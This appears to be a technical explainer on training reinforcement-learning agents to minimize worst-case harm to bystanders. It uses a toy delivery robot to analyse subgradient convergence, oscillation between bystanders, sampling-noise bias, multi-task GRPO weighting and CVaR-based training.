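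The final policy can also include avoidable harm. Harms of 1 and 0.2 have the same worst case as harms of 1 and 0.9, so the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer the first pair. Lin and colleagues state more generally that a solution that minimizes the worst-case harm is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for everyone at once. Unless the solution is unique, there may still be an alternative that is better for some and worse for nobody.

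Discarding the other gradients is also wasteful, because the agent must estimate every bystander's harm to find the largest, and the same episodes could usually supply the other gradients. The active bystander's gradient does give the steepest direction for the stated objective whenever there is no tie, and with infinitely small steps the hard maximum would lose nothing until a tie occurred. But real updates are large enough to change the ranking, and the agent could have used the discarded gradients to predict that change.

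### How many steps it takes

Since the objective can rise from one step to the next, the standard convergence proof follows the distance to the solution. For a convex function f with minimum value f* at x*, Boyd and Mutapcic show that a step along subgradient g satisfies

(new distance)² ≤ (old distance)² − 2α(f(x) − f*) + α²‖g‖²

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The middle term brings x closer to x*, and the last term is the possible cost of overshooting. If α is small enough, the middle term is larger and the distance falls, even when f rises. From θ = 0.20, a step with α = 0.08 takes the robot to 0.28. The worst-case harm goes up from 0.80 to 0.84, but the distance to the solution drops from 0.05 to 0.03.

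Adding up this inequality over k steps gives a bound on the best value found so far. Let R be an upper limit on the initial distance and G an upper limit on the length of any subgradient. With a fixed step size, the bound approaches G²α/2, so the guarantee never becomes exact. If the designer knows k in advance, the best fixed step size is R/(G√k), and the bound becomes

f_best − f* ≤ RG/√k

Guaranteeing an error of at most ε therefore takes (RG/ε)² steps. For the robot starting at θ = 1, R is 0.75 and G is 3, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 50,625 steps. That many steps are enough even for the hardest function with the same R and G. The robot needs only about 225 with the corresponding step size. Boyd and Mutapcic describe the method as very slow. When they tested it on the maximum of 100 linear functions of 20 variables, longer steps made faster progress but ended farther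 from the minimum.

Lin and colleagues report that the number of steps needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε for gradient descent on smooth convex functions and 1/ε² for subgradient methods on convex functions with kinks. Making the error ten times smaller thus takes about ten times as many steps in the smooth case and a hundred times as many with kinks. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University present a theorem by Yurii Nesterov showing that no method that builds its steps only from the subgradients it has received can improve on the 1/ε² rate in general. For any such method, there is a function on which the error after k steps is at least RG / (2(1 + √(k + 1))), provided that k is smaller than the number of parameters. Neural networks usually have enough parameters to meet this condition.

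The theorem applies to algorithms that use no information about the function except its subgradients. A designer who minimizes a worst-case harm term also knows that it is a maximum over separate harms, each of which may be smooth. Using this structure can restore the 1/ε rate, for example by smoothing the maximum. *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reaches nearly the same rate without smoothing, using an algorithm that updates the policy and the weights together, twice per round. After T steps, its error is roughly proportional to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for a subgradient method. However, this guarantee applies to the average of the return vectors during training, not to the final policy.

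### When harms are not convex in the policy

The robot's harms are linear in θ, so their maximum is convex. But even a single return need not be concave in the action probabilities, so the step counts for convex objectives don't apply to policy-gradient training in general.

Some guarantees still hold for tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state. Wang and Zou proved that, for these policies, every stationary point of their robust objective is a global optimum if training episodes can start in any state. Their subgradient method therefore converges to the best policy when step sizes decrease, but they did not prove how quickly. For a smoothed version of the objective, they proved that a number of steps proportional to 1/ε³ is enough to get within ε of the optimum.

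Both of these results assume exact gradients. Wang and Zou also take the maximum over what the environment might do, not over bystanders, so their proof doesn't directly cover the worst-case harm term. The anchor-changing algorithm does cover a minimum over several returns, with a global guarantee, but it too assumes exact gradients and a table of parameters. For a neural-network policy, standard theory guarantees at most convergence to a stationary point, where some weighted average of the active gradients is zero but the policy can be far from the best one.

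### Using every nearly active bystander

An agent can avoid relying on a single gradient without changing the objective. *Steepest Descent for Optimization Problems with Nondifferentiable Cost Functionals*, by Bertsekas and Mitter, proves that the direction of steepest descent at a tie is the negative of the shortest subgradient. For the cautious robot at θ = 0.25, a weight of w_A on A gives the subgradient (4w_A − 1, −1), which is shortest when w_A is 0.25. The robot then moves along the negative of (0, −1), which is (0, 1). This leaves θ unchanged and raises c, so both harms fall.

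At θ = 0.26, though, only A is active, so the same rule returns A's gradient. Bertsekas and Mitter explain that the steepest direction can change abruptly near a kink, so an algorithm that uses it with a line search may "jam". They therefore enlarge the set of subgradients by a tolerance ε. For the original robot, the enlarged set contains every weighted average of the two gradients whose weights bring Σ_i w_i · h_i within ε of the largest harm. At θ = 0.26, this set includes zero once ε reaches 0.03, which is how far the worst-case harm there exceeds its minimum. For any convex function, if the enlarged set contains zero, the function's value at the current point is within ε of its minimum. If the set doesn't contain zero, moving along the negative of its shortest vector can lower the function by more than ε.

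Calculating the enlarged set exactly is often impractical, so later algorithms approximate it. Bundle methods keep subgradients from earlier steps and use them to model the function around the current point. This is harder when the function isn't convex, because an old gradient may come from a point so far away that it misrepresents the function near the current point (Helou, Santos and Simões, 2017, *A Fast Gradient and Function Sampling Method for Finite Max-Functions*).

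Gradient sampling collects new gradients instead. At each step it picks random points within a small radius, calculates the gradient at each one, and moves along the negative of their shortest weighted average. When that average is close to zero, it shrinks the radius. Near the cautious robot's kink, the sample would usually include points on both sides, which would let the method find the direction that helps both bystanders. But at each step the standard version needs more gradients than there are parameters, and it also has to solve a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A policy with a million parameters would require more than a million gradients for one update. Burke and colleagues describe a variant in which the number of sampled gradients doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

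For bystanders, there is a more economical approach, because the agent knows which harms make up the maximum. It doesn't need to sample nearby policies to discover that B is about to become the worst off, since B's estimated harm already shows it. Burke and colleagues describe an algorithm by Hare and Nutini that uses this kind of knowledge, estimating gradients only for the functions whose values are close to the maximum. Applied to harms, the agent would choose weights that solve

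min over w of ‖ Σ_i w_i · ∇h_i ‖²

where the sum includes only bystanders whose harm is within some margin of the largest, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Unless the minimum is zero, a small enough step along the negative of the resulting vector lowers every harm in the sum. The cost is one gradient per nearly active bystander and a quadratic program with one unknown for each of them.

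If the margin is too narrow, the agent again follows one bystander's gradient at a time, and if it is too wide, the agent stops too early. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) stops early in this way because it solves the same problem with all objectives included, whatever their current values. It stops when no direction improves every objective. For the original robot at θ = 0.5, the slopes are 3 and −1, and weights of 0.25 and 0.75 cancel them out. MGDA would stop there, with a worst-case harm of 1.5, twice the achievable minimum, because the robot can't reduce the harm to A without increasing the harm to B. A worst-case objective requires that tradeoff until the two harms are nearly equal.

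It is also unclear whether the extra computation is worthwhile with neural networks. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which many methods of this family did not significantly outperform well-tuned, or even random, fixed weights. Those studies concerned deep multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about worst-case harm. In reinforcement learning, any version that relies on a line search would also require the agent to run new episodes to compare the worst-case harm at each candidate step size.

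## Why does training swing from one bystander to another?

An agent that follows only the active bystander's gradient tends to overshoot the point where harms are equal. A different bystander is then worst off, and the next update undoes some of the previous ones. With a fixed step size, the delivery robot repeats this in an exact cycle.

### A cycle of four updates

Suppose that the robot starts at θ = 0 and uses a step size of 0.1. The slope of the worst-case harm is −1 when B is active and 3 when A is active, so the updates are:

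| Share past A (θ) | Harm to A | Harm to B | Active bystander | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | B | +0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | B | +0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | B | +0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A | −0.3 |

The fourth update returns the robot to θ = 0, and the cycle repeats forever. The worst-case harm averages 0.9, compared with 0.75 for the best policy. The final policy's worst-case harm is between 0.8 and 1, depending on when training stops.

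Three of every four updates put all the weight on B, and the fourth puts it all on A, so the weights average 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B. These are the balancing weights, which solve the maximization over weights. The averages match them because the changes in θ cancel over a full cycle, so the average slope is zero, and only the balancing weights make it zero. Even without an exact cycle, the average slope over T updates is the total change in θ divided by −αT, where α is the step size. Since θ can't change by more than 1, this average approaches zero as training goes on, provided that no update has to stop short at θ = 0 or θ = 1. A designer can therefore find the balancing weights by averaging over many updates.

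The average policy is less accurate. The four values of θ average 0.15 instead of 0.25, which gives a worst-case harm of 0.85.

### Smaller and shrinking steps

With a step size of 0.02, the robot needs 13 updates to pass the kink. It then cycles through 0.26, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, with an average worst-case harm of 0.78. This average follows from the inequality for the distance to the solution, which is an equality here because both harms are linear in θ. The distance is the same at the start and end of a cycle, so the average excess over the minimum is α/2 times the average squared slope. The average squared slope is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3, which makes the excess 1.5α, or 0.15 for the earlier step size of 0.1 and 0.03 for 0.02. Smaller steps make the swings smaller, but B still determines three updates out of four.

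Shrinking the step size during training can eliminate the excess. Boyd and Mutapcic prove convergence for any convex function with bounded subgradients if the step sizes approach zero while their sum grows without limit. A step size of 0.1/√k at update k meets both conditions. Once the robot has crossed the kink, its excess is at most about three times the latest step size, or about 0.03 after 100 updates and 0.003 after 10,000. Step sizes of 0.1/k² add up to only 0.16, so the robot never reaches θ = 0.25.

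A designer who knows more about the problem can use a faster schedule. *Revisiting the Geometrically Decaying Step Size* (2025) proves that multiplying the step size by a constant factor after each update can make the error shrink geometrically, even on functions with kinks, if the function has a positive condition number. The robot converges at this rate if each step is 10% shorter than the last, but it stops short of θ = 0.2 if each step is half as long as the last.

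On convex problems, even a fixed step size can give a good final policy if it suits the planned length of training. Zamani and Glineur (2023), in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods*, calculate that with the best fixed step size, the guaranteed error of the last point after N updates is √(1 + ln(N)/4) times the smallest any subgradient method can guarantee, or about 1.8 times for 10,000 updates. They also construct a schedule that removes this factor, but it depends on N, and no single schedule is optimal for every stopping time.

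### A game between a learner and an opponent

The same behaviour appears in a two-player game. The learner chooses the policy to minimise the weighted harm, Σ_i w_i · h_i, and an opponent chooses the weights to maximise it. Training on a hard maximum corresponds to an opponent who always puts all the weight on the worst-off bystander. At θ = 0.25 and w_A = 0.25, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, so this pair is an equilibrium.

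A player's regret is how much better they would have done over all rounds with the best fixed choice, given what the other player did. In the four-step cycle, the learner's weighted harm is 0.9 per round. Any fixed θ would have given 0.75 against the same weights, so the learner's regret is 0.15 per round. The opponent gets 0.9 per round but would have got only 0.85 by always choosing B, so the opponent's regret is −0.05 per round.

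*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives the standard result that connects regret to equilibrium. It concerns the gap between the largest weighted harm an opponent could cause against the average policy and the smallest a learner could achieve against the average weights. This gap is at most the sum of the two players' regrets per round. In the cycle, the gap is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, which equals the sum of the regrets, 0.15 − 0.05.

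Many learning rules, including gradient descent with suitable step sizes, drive regret per round toward zero. The players' average choices then approach an equilibrium, which is called average-iterate convergence. Low regret does not guarantee last-iterate convergence, in which the choices at the end of training approach an equilibrium, because a player can have low regret while circling the solution forever. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020) reports that the last iterate commonly diverges or cycles.

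Changing the weights gradually, as Group DRO does in supervised learning, doesn't solve this by itself. The robot's weighted harm is

0.75 + 4(θ − 0.25)(w_A − 0.25)

so the slope in θ depends only on the weight, and the slope in the weight depends only on θ. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium grows by 7.7% per round, until θ or w_A reaches 0 or 1. With steps of 0.01 it grows by 0.08%, which is slower but still in the wrong direction. An opponent who always picks the worst-off bystander at least pushes θ back as soon as it crosses 0.25. Gradual weights respond late, so the robot keeps moving away from the bystander who used to be worst off.

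### Why averaging is awkward for neural networks

Averaging policies is easy when a robot makes one decision per episode and a table stores the probability of every action. With longer episodes, the agent has to average the policies' visit counts, d(s, a), instead. A neural network stores neither the action probabilities nor the visit counts in a table.

Averaging the network's parameters does not have the same effect as averaging its policies. Suppose one parameter x sets the robot's policy through θ = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and training ends with x at −5 three times and at 5 once. The four values of θ average 0.253, which gives a worst-case harm of 0.76. The average parameter is −2.5, which gives θ = 0.076 and a worst-case harm of 0.92. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in a task with only two states. The average policy converged when they used a table,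 but averaging network parameters did not.

Another option is to keep all the policies. In *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) study the game with a learner that trains a new solution each round for the current weights. The opponent sets each weight in proportion to the exponential of that objective's accumulated loss. If the learner solves each round exactly and losses lie between 0 and 1, choosing one of the T solutions at random gives a worst expected loss within √(2 ln m / T) of the optimum, where m is the number of objectives. With two objectives, guaranteeing a loss within 0.01 of the optimum takes about 14,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues also prove that finding a single robust solution is NP-hard in general. When losses are convex in a model's predictions, they can average the networks' predictions instead of choosing one network at random,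 but they still have to store and run every network.

According to Liu and colleagues, game-playing systems usually work around this by storing snapshots of the network and picking one at random, or by training a second network to imitate the average policy. Snapshots take up memory, and the second network adds its own errors. Their algorithm instead has a best-iterate guarantee, meaning that at least one policy during training is close to an equilibrium of a slightly modified game, though the designer still has to find out which one.

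Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that selecting a policy at random from a mixture satisfies safety constraints only on average over the random choice, and that any one policy may violate them badly. If the designer draws one policy from the robot's cycle and deploys it permanently, there is a one-in-four chance that it has θ = 0, which causes a harm of 1 to B. Drawing a new policy for each episode avoids this, but only for bystanders whose harms average out over episodes.

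### Making the last policy converge

Constrained reinforcement learning has the same difficulty because it leads to a similar game. The agent maximizes reward while keeping other quantities within limits, and an opponent raises the penalty on a limit when the agent breaks it. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the agent alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but didn't accomplish the task.

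Moskovitz and colleagues propose ReLOAD, which replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This "optimistic" gradient anticipates the other player's next change, so the path spirals inward instead of circling. Both players have to use it, since the paper proves that one optimistic player is not always enough. With ReLOAD, the walker learned a kneeling walk that satisfied both demands. ReLOAD also scored higher at the end of training than the standard methods on all five control tasks, which were selected because training on them tends to oscillate. The convergence proof covers problems that are convex in how often the agent takes each action, but not neural networks.

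Regularization can also stop the cycling. Lu and colleagues reward randomness in the policy and discourage large penalty weights, so the game has a single solution and the last policy converges to it. When the policy and the weights each take one step per round, reaching an error of ε takes a number of policy updates roughly proportional to 1/ε^3.5. For an algorithm that nearly solves for the best policy before each change in the weights, the number is roughly proportional to 1/ε². Reducing the error tenfold takes about 3,200 times as many updates with the first algorithm and about 100 times as many with the second. These results cover policies stored as tables or built on linear functions of known features, but again not neural networks.

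### Weight collapse in a language model

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, observed the swings while training a language model on several reasoning tasks. Each task corresponds to a bystander, with the negative of its average reward as the harm. The main tasks were Countdown (combining numbers to reach a target), Zebra (logic puzzles) and a text version of ARC (inferring a rule from three examples).

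GRPO, the underlying algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Answers that score above the average then become more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, or every answer is right, all these differences are zero. The GRPO loss can therefore be the same for a task the model fails completely and one it has mastered. A method that increases the weight of tasks with a high loss could fail to increase the weight of the failing task, so Ramesh and colleagues update the task weights using the actual rewards.

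These weights came from a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Under a strict worst-task objective, nearly all the weight moved to the task with the lowest reward, stayed there until another task became worse, and then jumped to that task. Countdown received almost no weight after the first few steps, and both worst-task and average accuracy were low. Updating the weights by gradient steps did not prevent this collapse, because the objective keeps pushing weight toward the worst task and the exponential in the softmax amplifies the shift.

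Multi-Task GRPO (MT-GRPO) also considers whether each task is improving. It shifts weight toward tasks with a low value of

I_k + λ · J_k

where J_k is the average reward on task k, I_k is the change in its GRPO objective after the latest policy update, and λ sets how much the current reward counts. A weak task that is improving quickly needs less extra weight than one that has stalled. This rule approximates a problem that, in terms of harms, is

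min over w of ½ ‖ Σ_i w_i · ∇h_i ‖² − λ Σ_i w_i · h_i

With λ = 0, this is the problem MGDA solves. For the delivery robot with λ between 0 and 4, the solution is w_A = 0.25 + λ(θ − 0.25)/4, so the weight changes smoothly with θ instead of jumping. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance to θ = 0.25, and there is no cycle. When λ exceeds 20, each update near the kink overshoots θ = 0.25 and lands farther away than it started, so the swings return. MT-GRPO takes only one small step toward the solution per update and estimates improvement from noisy batches.

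Task weights also have to change the mix of prompts the model learns from. Prompts whose answers all receive the same reward contribute no gradient, and ARC had many more of them than Zebra. MT-GRPO's sampler sets a target number of useful prompts for each task, discards prompts that contribute no gradient, and draws replacements until it meets the targets or reaches a limit. It also draws more prompts from tasks that usually lose many. Without fixed targets, ARC had an average weight of 0.63 but made up only 0.36 of the training batches. With the full sampler, both figures were 0.43, and ARC accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.8%.

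Ramesh and colleagues compared MT-GRPO with ordinary GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that also replaces prompts without a gradient but doesn't preserve the proportions of tasks. The accuracy on the worst task was:

| Model and tasks | GRPO | DAPO | MT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, three tasks | 30.3% | 52.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, nine tasks (three difficulty levels of each) | about 30% | about 40% | 46.3% |
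| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, ARC and science questions | 15.0% | 25.0% | 37.6% |

Each MT-GRPO update took about 10% longer than a DAPO update, but in the three-task experiment MT-GRPO reached 50% worst-task accuracy in 39 hours instead of 98. In the nine-task experiment, a larger λ raised worst-task accuracy and lowered average accuracy.

The adaptive weights account for only part of these gains. In the three-task experiment, using them without the sampler raised worst-task accuracy from 30.3% to 41.9% but reduced average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%. The sampler with equal, fixed weights reached 54.6% on the worst task and 68.9% on average. Adding adaptive weights to the sampler raised worst-task accuracy by about 4 points. A simpler fix that pulls the scores behind the softmax back toward zero matched MT-GRPO's worst-task accuracy with three tasks and had a higher average. With nine tasks,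 it did worse than MT-GRPO, and when the pull was strong, it also did worse than DAPO.

### When swings are harmless

Jumps in the weights do no damage if training for one bystander doesn't undo progress for another. Suppose the robot had one setting that reduced only A's harm and another that reduced only B's. The weights would still alternate between A and B, but both harms would keep falling. The cycle in the original example occurs because the robot has a single parameter, and changing it to reduce one bystander's harm increases the other's.

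The length of each swing also matters. Frequent small swings keep the policy close to the solution, but a network trained on one task for a long time can lose what it learned on the others. When Ramesh and colleagues trained on the three task families one after another, for 240 steps each, accuracy on earlier families fell after each switch. The best of these runs reached 41.1% on its worst task, compared with 46.3% for MT-GRPO.

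Swings may be acceptable if the agent is already in use while it learns and each bystander's harms add up over time. Over the robot's cycle, A's harm averages 0.45 and B's averages 0.85, so even B's average is below the average worst-case harm of 0.9. But a lower average over time doesn't protect bystanders if the designer deploys only the final policy, or if a single bad period can do lasting damage. The designer then needs to check the worst-case harm of the deployed policy and look at training runs individually, since averaging over several can hide the swings.

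## How does sampling noise distort the learning signal?

An agent never observes the expected harms h_i directly. It estimates them by averaging the harm to each bystander over a finite batch of episodes or by using a learned value function, and both kinds of estimate contain errors. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel in a sum of harms, but a maximum is more likely to select a bystander whose harm the agent has overestimated. Noise therefore affects both the estimated worst-case harm and which bystander's gradient the agent follows.

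### Why the largest estimate is too high

Suppose ten bystanders suffer the same harm, and the estimates of that harm have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average. This overestimate is 0.56 for two bystanders, 0.85 for three and 1.70 for fourteen, so it grows slowly with the number of bystanders.

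*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value and then find it falls short of the estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the values are equal, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors. When they are one standard error apart, the excess is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard errors apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The bias is therefore largest at a tie, which is where training on a worst-case harm term usually leads.

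Errors that shift every bystander's estimated harm equally don't change the ranking. For two bystanders with equal true harm and normal errors, the bias is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between their estimates. Measuring both harms in the same episodes reduces the bias if they tend to rise together, but increases it if one tends to rise when the other falls, as with the delivery robot.

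Q-learning has the same problem when it takes the maximum over actions. According to *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022), it estimates the expected maximum value of a state instead of the maximum expected value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that errors can push this maximum above the true value even if they average to zero across the actions. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, explain that the excess spreads to earlier states because Q-learning uses the inflated value to update their estimates. A worst-case harm term avoids this feedback if the agent estimates each bystander's harm separately and takes the maximum only once, at the end.

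The usual remedy in Q-learning is to choose the best action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) notes that this replaces the upward bias with a downward one. For harms, the agent could identify the worst-off bystander from one half of a batch and estimate that bystander's harm from the other half. This estimate would not be too high on average, but the agent could still follow the wrong bystander's gradient. Choosing from half the data makes this mistake more likely.

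Separating the data can also reduce performance. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two value functions on different samples and compared them with Double DQN, which trains only one. Across 57 Atari games, their method overestimated less in 42 and performed better in 47. In tests on 11 of the games, giving each value function its own store of experience reduced overestimation further. But it also lowered performance, slightly when the two functions shared most of a network and substantially when they had separate networks.

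### The robot with 100 deliveries

Suppose the robot is at its best policy, θ = 0.25, and estimates both harms from 100 deliveries. If 30 of them happen to pass A, the estimated harms are 0.9 to A and 0.7 to B. If only 20 do, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.8. The larger estimate is above the true value of 0.75 in both cases, and it averages 0.82 over many batches. An agent that takes the maximum within each batch is therefore estimating the expected worst harm of a batch, not the largest expected harm.

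The robot picks A as the worst-off bystander when more than 25 deliveries pass A, which happens in 45% of batches. The harms tie in another 9%, so with ties broken at random, the robot picks A 49% of the time, well above the balancing weight of 0.25. Even with exact slopes of 3 and −1, the average slope is therefore about 0.97 instead of zero, which pushes the robot away from the best policy.

With small steps, θ falls until the robot picks A in only a quarter of batches. This happens at about 0.22, or slightly higher if the robot always resolves ties in favour of B. The following figures assume exact slopes, so that only the choice of bystander is noisy:

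| Deliveries per batch | Average estimated worst harm at θ = 0.25 | θ where updates settle | Worst-case harm there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.819 | 0.222 | 0.778 |
| 1,000 | 0.772 | 0.241 | 0.759 |
| 10,000 | 0.757 | 0.247 | 0.753 |

Reducing these errors tenfold takes a hundred times as many deliveries. Larger batches narrow the range of policies around θ = 0.25 in which the robot often picks the wrong bystander, but at θ = 0.25 itself the robot still picks A about half the time.

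### Noise as an unintended smoothing

Noise also removes the kink from the average update. If p_A is the probability of picking A, the average slope is 4p_A − 1. It rises gradually from −1 to 3 as θ increases, instead of jumping at 0.25. Le Lidec, Schramm and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems*, describe a deliberate version of this, randomized smoothing, which replaces a function g with

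g_ε(x) = E[ g(x + εZ) ]

where Z is random noise and ε sets its size. A smaller ε keeps g_ε closer to g but makes it less smooth. The robot does almost the same thing by accident, because it uses the slope of the worst-case harm at the observed share of deliveries past A instead of at θ. In a batch of 100 deliveries, the observed share differs from θ by about 0.04, which is the effective ε.

Smoothing makes the average slope small near the point where updates settle, but it moves that point from 0.25 to 0.22. A designer can reduce deliberately added noise as training proceeds, but sampling noise shrinks only if the agent collects more data or uses its existing data better.

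Random actions are another source of smoothing. Le Lidec and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to lift a cube off the floor. A slight upward force doesn't move the cube, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based algorithm gets stuck. When the forces vary at random, some lift the cube, so the average outcome has a useful gradient. They offer this as one reason policy-gradient methods can handle contact and friction.

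However, random actions don't smooth the maximum over bystanders, because each h_i is already an average over the policy's random actions when the agent takes the maximum. The delivery robot chooses its route at random, but its worst-case harm still has a kink at θ = 0.25. To smooth that kink, the designer would have to vary θ, estimate the worst-case harm of each resulting policy and average the results, which takes a separate batch of episodes for each value of θ.

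### Why the gradient estimate is biased

The gradient of any smooth function f of the harms is

∇f(h) = Σ_i (∂f/∂h_i) · ∇h_i

When f is a sum, every ∂f/∂h_i equals 1, so unbiased estimates of the ∇h_i give an unbiased gradient. When f is nonlinear, these derivatives depend on the harms and must be estimated too, which introduces two errors.

Using the same batch for both parts of the product introduces an error. At θ = 0.25, REINFORCE estimates the slope of A's harm as 12 times the observed share of deliveries past A. This estimate is correct on average, because 12 × 0.25 is 3. But the robot picks A only when that share is high, and in those batches the estimate averages 3.4. As a result, the average update slope rises from 0.97 to about 1.15, and the point where updates settle moves from 0.222 to about 0.216.

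Separate batches remove this correlation but leave the other error, a bias that arises because the average of a nonlinear function differs from the function of the average. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that this bias is at most proportional to 1/√B for a batch of B episodes if the derivatives of f change at a limited rate. If the derivatives are also smooth, the bound is proportional to 1/B. Neither result covers a hard maximum, whose derivatives jump when its largest inputs are tied.

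The log-sum-exp relaxation, μ log Σ exp(h_i/μ), is smooth, but sampling noise biases its gradient too. The gradient gives bystander i the weight exp(h_i/μ) / Σ_j exp(h_j/μ), which is nonlinear in the harms. At θ = 0.22, the harm is 0.66 for bystander A and 0.78 for the other. With μ = 0.05, the correct weight on A is 0.08, but weights calculated from batches of 100 deliveries average about 0.26. With μ = 0.5, the correct weight and the batch average are both about 0.44. The relaxation therefore reduces the bias only if μ is large compared with the noise in the estimated difference between the harms.

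### Getting better estimates

The simplest remedy for the remaining bias is a larger batch, but collecting one at every update takes many episodes. The earlier analysis in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* required a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε⁴ to come within ε of the best policy. Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce this to roughly 1/ε², apart from any error caused by the limits of the policy class. Making the error ten times smaller then takes about 100 times as many episodes, rather than 10,000 times as many.

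Multi-level Monte Carlo imitates a large batch with far fewer episodes on average. At each update, the agent draws a random level q with probability 1/2^q and collects 2^q episodes. It calculates the derivative of f from the first episode alone, then adds 2^q times the difference between the derivative from all the episodes and the derivative from the first half of them. Multiplying by 2^q offsets the low probability of reaching level q, so the estimate matches, on average, the one the largest allowed batch would give. If that batch has 1,024 episodes, the agent collects about ten per update on average. However, individual estimates are much noisier, since at the highest level the agent multiplies a small difference by 1,024. For smooth functions such as log-sum-exp, ordinary batches with size proportional to 1/ε achieve the same overall rate.

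Another option is to keep a running average of each bystander's harm. If the agent gives the newest batch a weight of 0.1 and the previous average a weight of 0.9, the running average eventually has as little noise as 19 batches combined, provided the policy changes slowly. But it lags behind the policy by nine updates on average. At a step size of 0.1, the robot went through its cycle in four updates, so a running average would mostly reflect harm under policies the robot no longer used.

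Estimating harm to bystanders whom the agent rarely meets takes more data. Suppose that the robot meets bystander C on 1% of deliveries and does 90 units of harm each time, for an expected harm of 0.9. In 37% of batches of 100 deliveries, the robot never meets C, so C appears unharmed despite being the worst off. With batches of 1,000, this happens about once in 23,000 batches. A designer who controls the training environment can use fewer deliveries by having the robot meet C on half of them and giving each of those a fiftieth of its normal weight, which keeps the estimate of harm to C correct on average.

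### How much data a hard maximum wastes

Suppose a batch of 1,000 episodes involves ten bystanders, each appearing in 100 episodes. All 1,000 episodes contribute to the gradient of a sum of harms, but only the 100 with the apparently worst-off bystander contribute to the gradient of a hard maximum. The other 900 only help identify that bystander. The standard error of the hard maximum's gradient is about 3.2 times what it would be if all 1,000 episodes had involved that bystander. In general, with n equally common bystanders, matching that precision takes n times as many episodes.

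If every episode involves all ten bystanders, the agent can use the whole batch to estimate the active bystander's gradient. But some of those episodes may be uninformative, like the prompts in Multi-Task GRPO whose answers all received the same reward.

### Training on the worst few percent of episodes

Training on conditional value at risk (CVaR) wastes data in a similar way. At level α, CVaR is the average return in the worst fraction α of episodes, so a designer who wants to avoid rare disasters might maximize it with α = 0.05. The standard policy-gradient method runs a batch of episodes, finds the return that separates the worst 5% from the rest, and updates the policy using only the episodes below that return.

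In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues identified a more serious problem, which they call blindness to success. They trained an agent in a maze where the short path crosses a zone that is guarded in 20% of episodes. When a guard is present, the agent loses 32 points on average. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. The long path avoids the guard and gives the best CVaR. During training, the agent took it in up to half of the episodes, but none of those episodes were among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them.

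In most updates, the agent had wandered in all of the worst episodes until its return reached −32. The method multiplies each episode's gradient by the gap between its return and the 5% threshold. When these returns are equal, every gap is zero and the policy stops changing. Greenberg and colleagues prove that larger batches don't help. If the worst 25% of returns are identical and α is 0.05, the chance of escaping this state within a million updates of 400 episodes each is below one in ten million.

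The CeSoR algorithm starts by learning from all episodes and narrows to the worst fraction α over the first 80% of training. It also runs risky conditions more often than they naturally occur and reweights the results. In the maze, with gradual narrowing alone, the agent learned the short path because it no longer avoided risk strongly enough. With oversampling alone, it still failed to learn from successful episodes. With both, it learned the long path. But CeSoR needs some control over the environment, such as setting how often a guard appears.

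The parallel with bystanders is only partial. CVaR discards episodes because they went well, whereas a bystander's expected harm includes all episodes. An agent that uses the active bystander's gradient can therefore still learn from episodes in which it avoided harming that bystander. It fails to learn only what reduces harm to the others. The per-episode minimum in the Four-Room maze is closer to the CVaR problem, since it stayed at zero until the agent had collected both types of item.

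Later methods try to learn from every episode without giving up the CVaR objective. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe three:

- Policy mixing combines an ordinary policy with a more cautious one. It works mainly when the two agree in most states.
- Predictive CVaR learns to predict whether an episode will end among the worst, and weights rewards accordingly.
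- Return capping treats every return above a threshold as equal to the threshold, so a successful episode still counts as better than a bad one.

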